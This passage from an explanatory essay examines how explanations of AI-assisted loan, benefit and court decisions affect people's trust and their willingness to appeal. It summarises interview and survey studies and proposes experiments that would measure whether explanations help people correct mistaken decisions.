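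Thirteen of the 21 participants had a background in computing, engineering or law. People who lose a benefit payment will often have less training and less money for advice, so they probably need more help. Harvard CRCS recommends that public services ask applicants whether they want someone to help them, instead of only providing contact details. It also suggests that an algorithm could request more information when a case is close to the boundary. The lender could do this for an applicant who scored −0.1, and might learn about a missing repayment before refusing the loan.

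Interview participants agreed that people affected by an AI system's mistakes should not have to correct them. A few wanted compensation for the time they would lose to a mistaken accusation. One suggested that the city contact people and discuss the reasons before issuing any warning. This would take staff time, but it would spare people from having to appeal over a simple mistake.

Because the accusation was imaginary, the interviews show what people think they would need, which may differ from what would help them. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which users of a news recommendation system said they wanted explanations, but opened the same number of articles after receiving them. The interviews also had no second group that received a different explanation, so they show that people were dissatisfied with feature scores, but not that another kind of letter would lead to more successful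 challenges.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised a study of 859 British adults, who imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, one group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

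On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 after they read how the AI worked and 4.33 after they read how it had reached the recommendation.

An explanation that discourages someone from appealing can be helpful if the ruling is right. Appeals cost money and cause worry, and a participant in the 2019 workshops pointed out that an explanation might show someone that they had no reason to appeal. But if the ruling is wrong, the same explanation could persuade someone to give up their best chance of correcting it.

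As ResponseSource describes it, the experiment cannot separate these two effects, because it varied the explanation each group received but not whether the ruling was correct. Explaining how the AI system works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for explaining the recommendation. An explanation of how the system works gives people little information about whether it got their own case right, so it seems unlikely that most of the effect came from people recognising that they had a weak case.

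The researchers found that feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship. Courts should treat people with respect whether or not it affects appeals, but a respectful letter can contain a false fact, and a person who feels respected may be less inclined to check it. Binns and colleagues similarly warned in 2018 that a style of explanation might inflate people's sense that a decision was just by playing on cognitive biases.

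Defendants in real courts show a similar pattern. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* examined Dutch criminal cases that did not involve AI. Among 189 defendants, those who felt more fairly treated at their hearing were less inclined to protest against the outcome. The standardised coefficient was −0.45, which is substantial on a scale where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship. But this is a correlation, and defendants with less to complain about may also have felt better treated.

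Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explaining the outcome led people to question how the procedure worked, even though they felt better informed. The content of an explanation may therefore determine whether it reassures people or gives them grounds for a challenge.

A deployer cannot tell which is happening by counting appeals. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong. It tries three kinds of letter, with these invented results:

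| Letter | Appeals against 900 correct refusals | Appeals against 100 wrong refusals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| General description of the network | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| The data recorded about the applicant | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a fifth. But compared with no explanation, the general description leads people to challenge ten fewer mistakes, while the recorded data lead them to challenge 30 more. A lender that looked only at the total number of appeals would think the two letters equally successful. A useful test would vary both whether the decision is correct and how the lender explains it, and would rate an explanation as better only if it discouraged hopeless appeals without discouraging justified ones.

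### Tests that would measure more

None of these studies gave one group of laypeople a network's activations and another group a usable explanation. The conclusion that h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 do not help the applicant therefore depends mainly on what those numbers leave out, though the interviews about feature scores support it indirectly. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* cites a survey that compared formats including a verbal explanation, a decision tree and a neural network. It is more important to find out what people can do with each format.

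The loan example would make a simple experiment. Each participant would receive a bank statement showing a debt of €12,000 and a refusal based on a debt of €20,000. One group would get the activations, another the phrase "debt too high", a third the €17,500 counterfactual, and a fourth the recorded debt with its source. The researchers would ask everyone what they would do next and count how many reported the mistake. Other participants would get a bank statement that matched the file, to show how often each letter prompted a pointless complaint.

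The activations would probably do worst. It is harder to predict whether the counterfactual or the recorded debt would do best, since either could reveal the error, and lenders face this choice in practice. The researchers could also let participants ask for information before showing them any. In *Information That Matters* (2024), 24 people with no expertise in AI questioned researchers freely about automated systems for 15 minutes before seeing a prepared list of questions. A similar stage in the loan experiment would show how many people think of asking to see their file.

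Measuring reversals requires real decisions. Stewart's legal cases record real outcomes but do not show what caused them. A lender could test whether its letters make a difference by randomly assigning two versions that both met its legal duties. Reviewers who did not know which letter each person received would then check a random sample of refusals from both groups, including refusals nobody had challenged. The lender would correct every mistake they found and compare the share of wrongly refused people in each group who had already won a reversal on their own.
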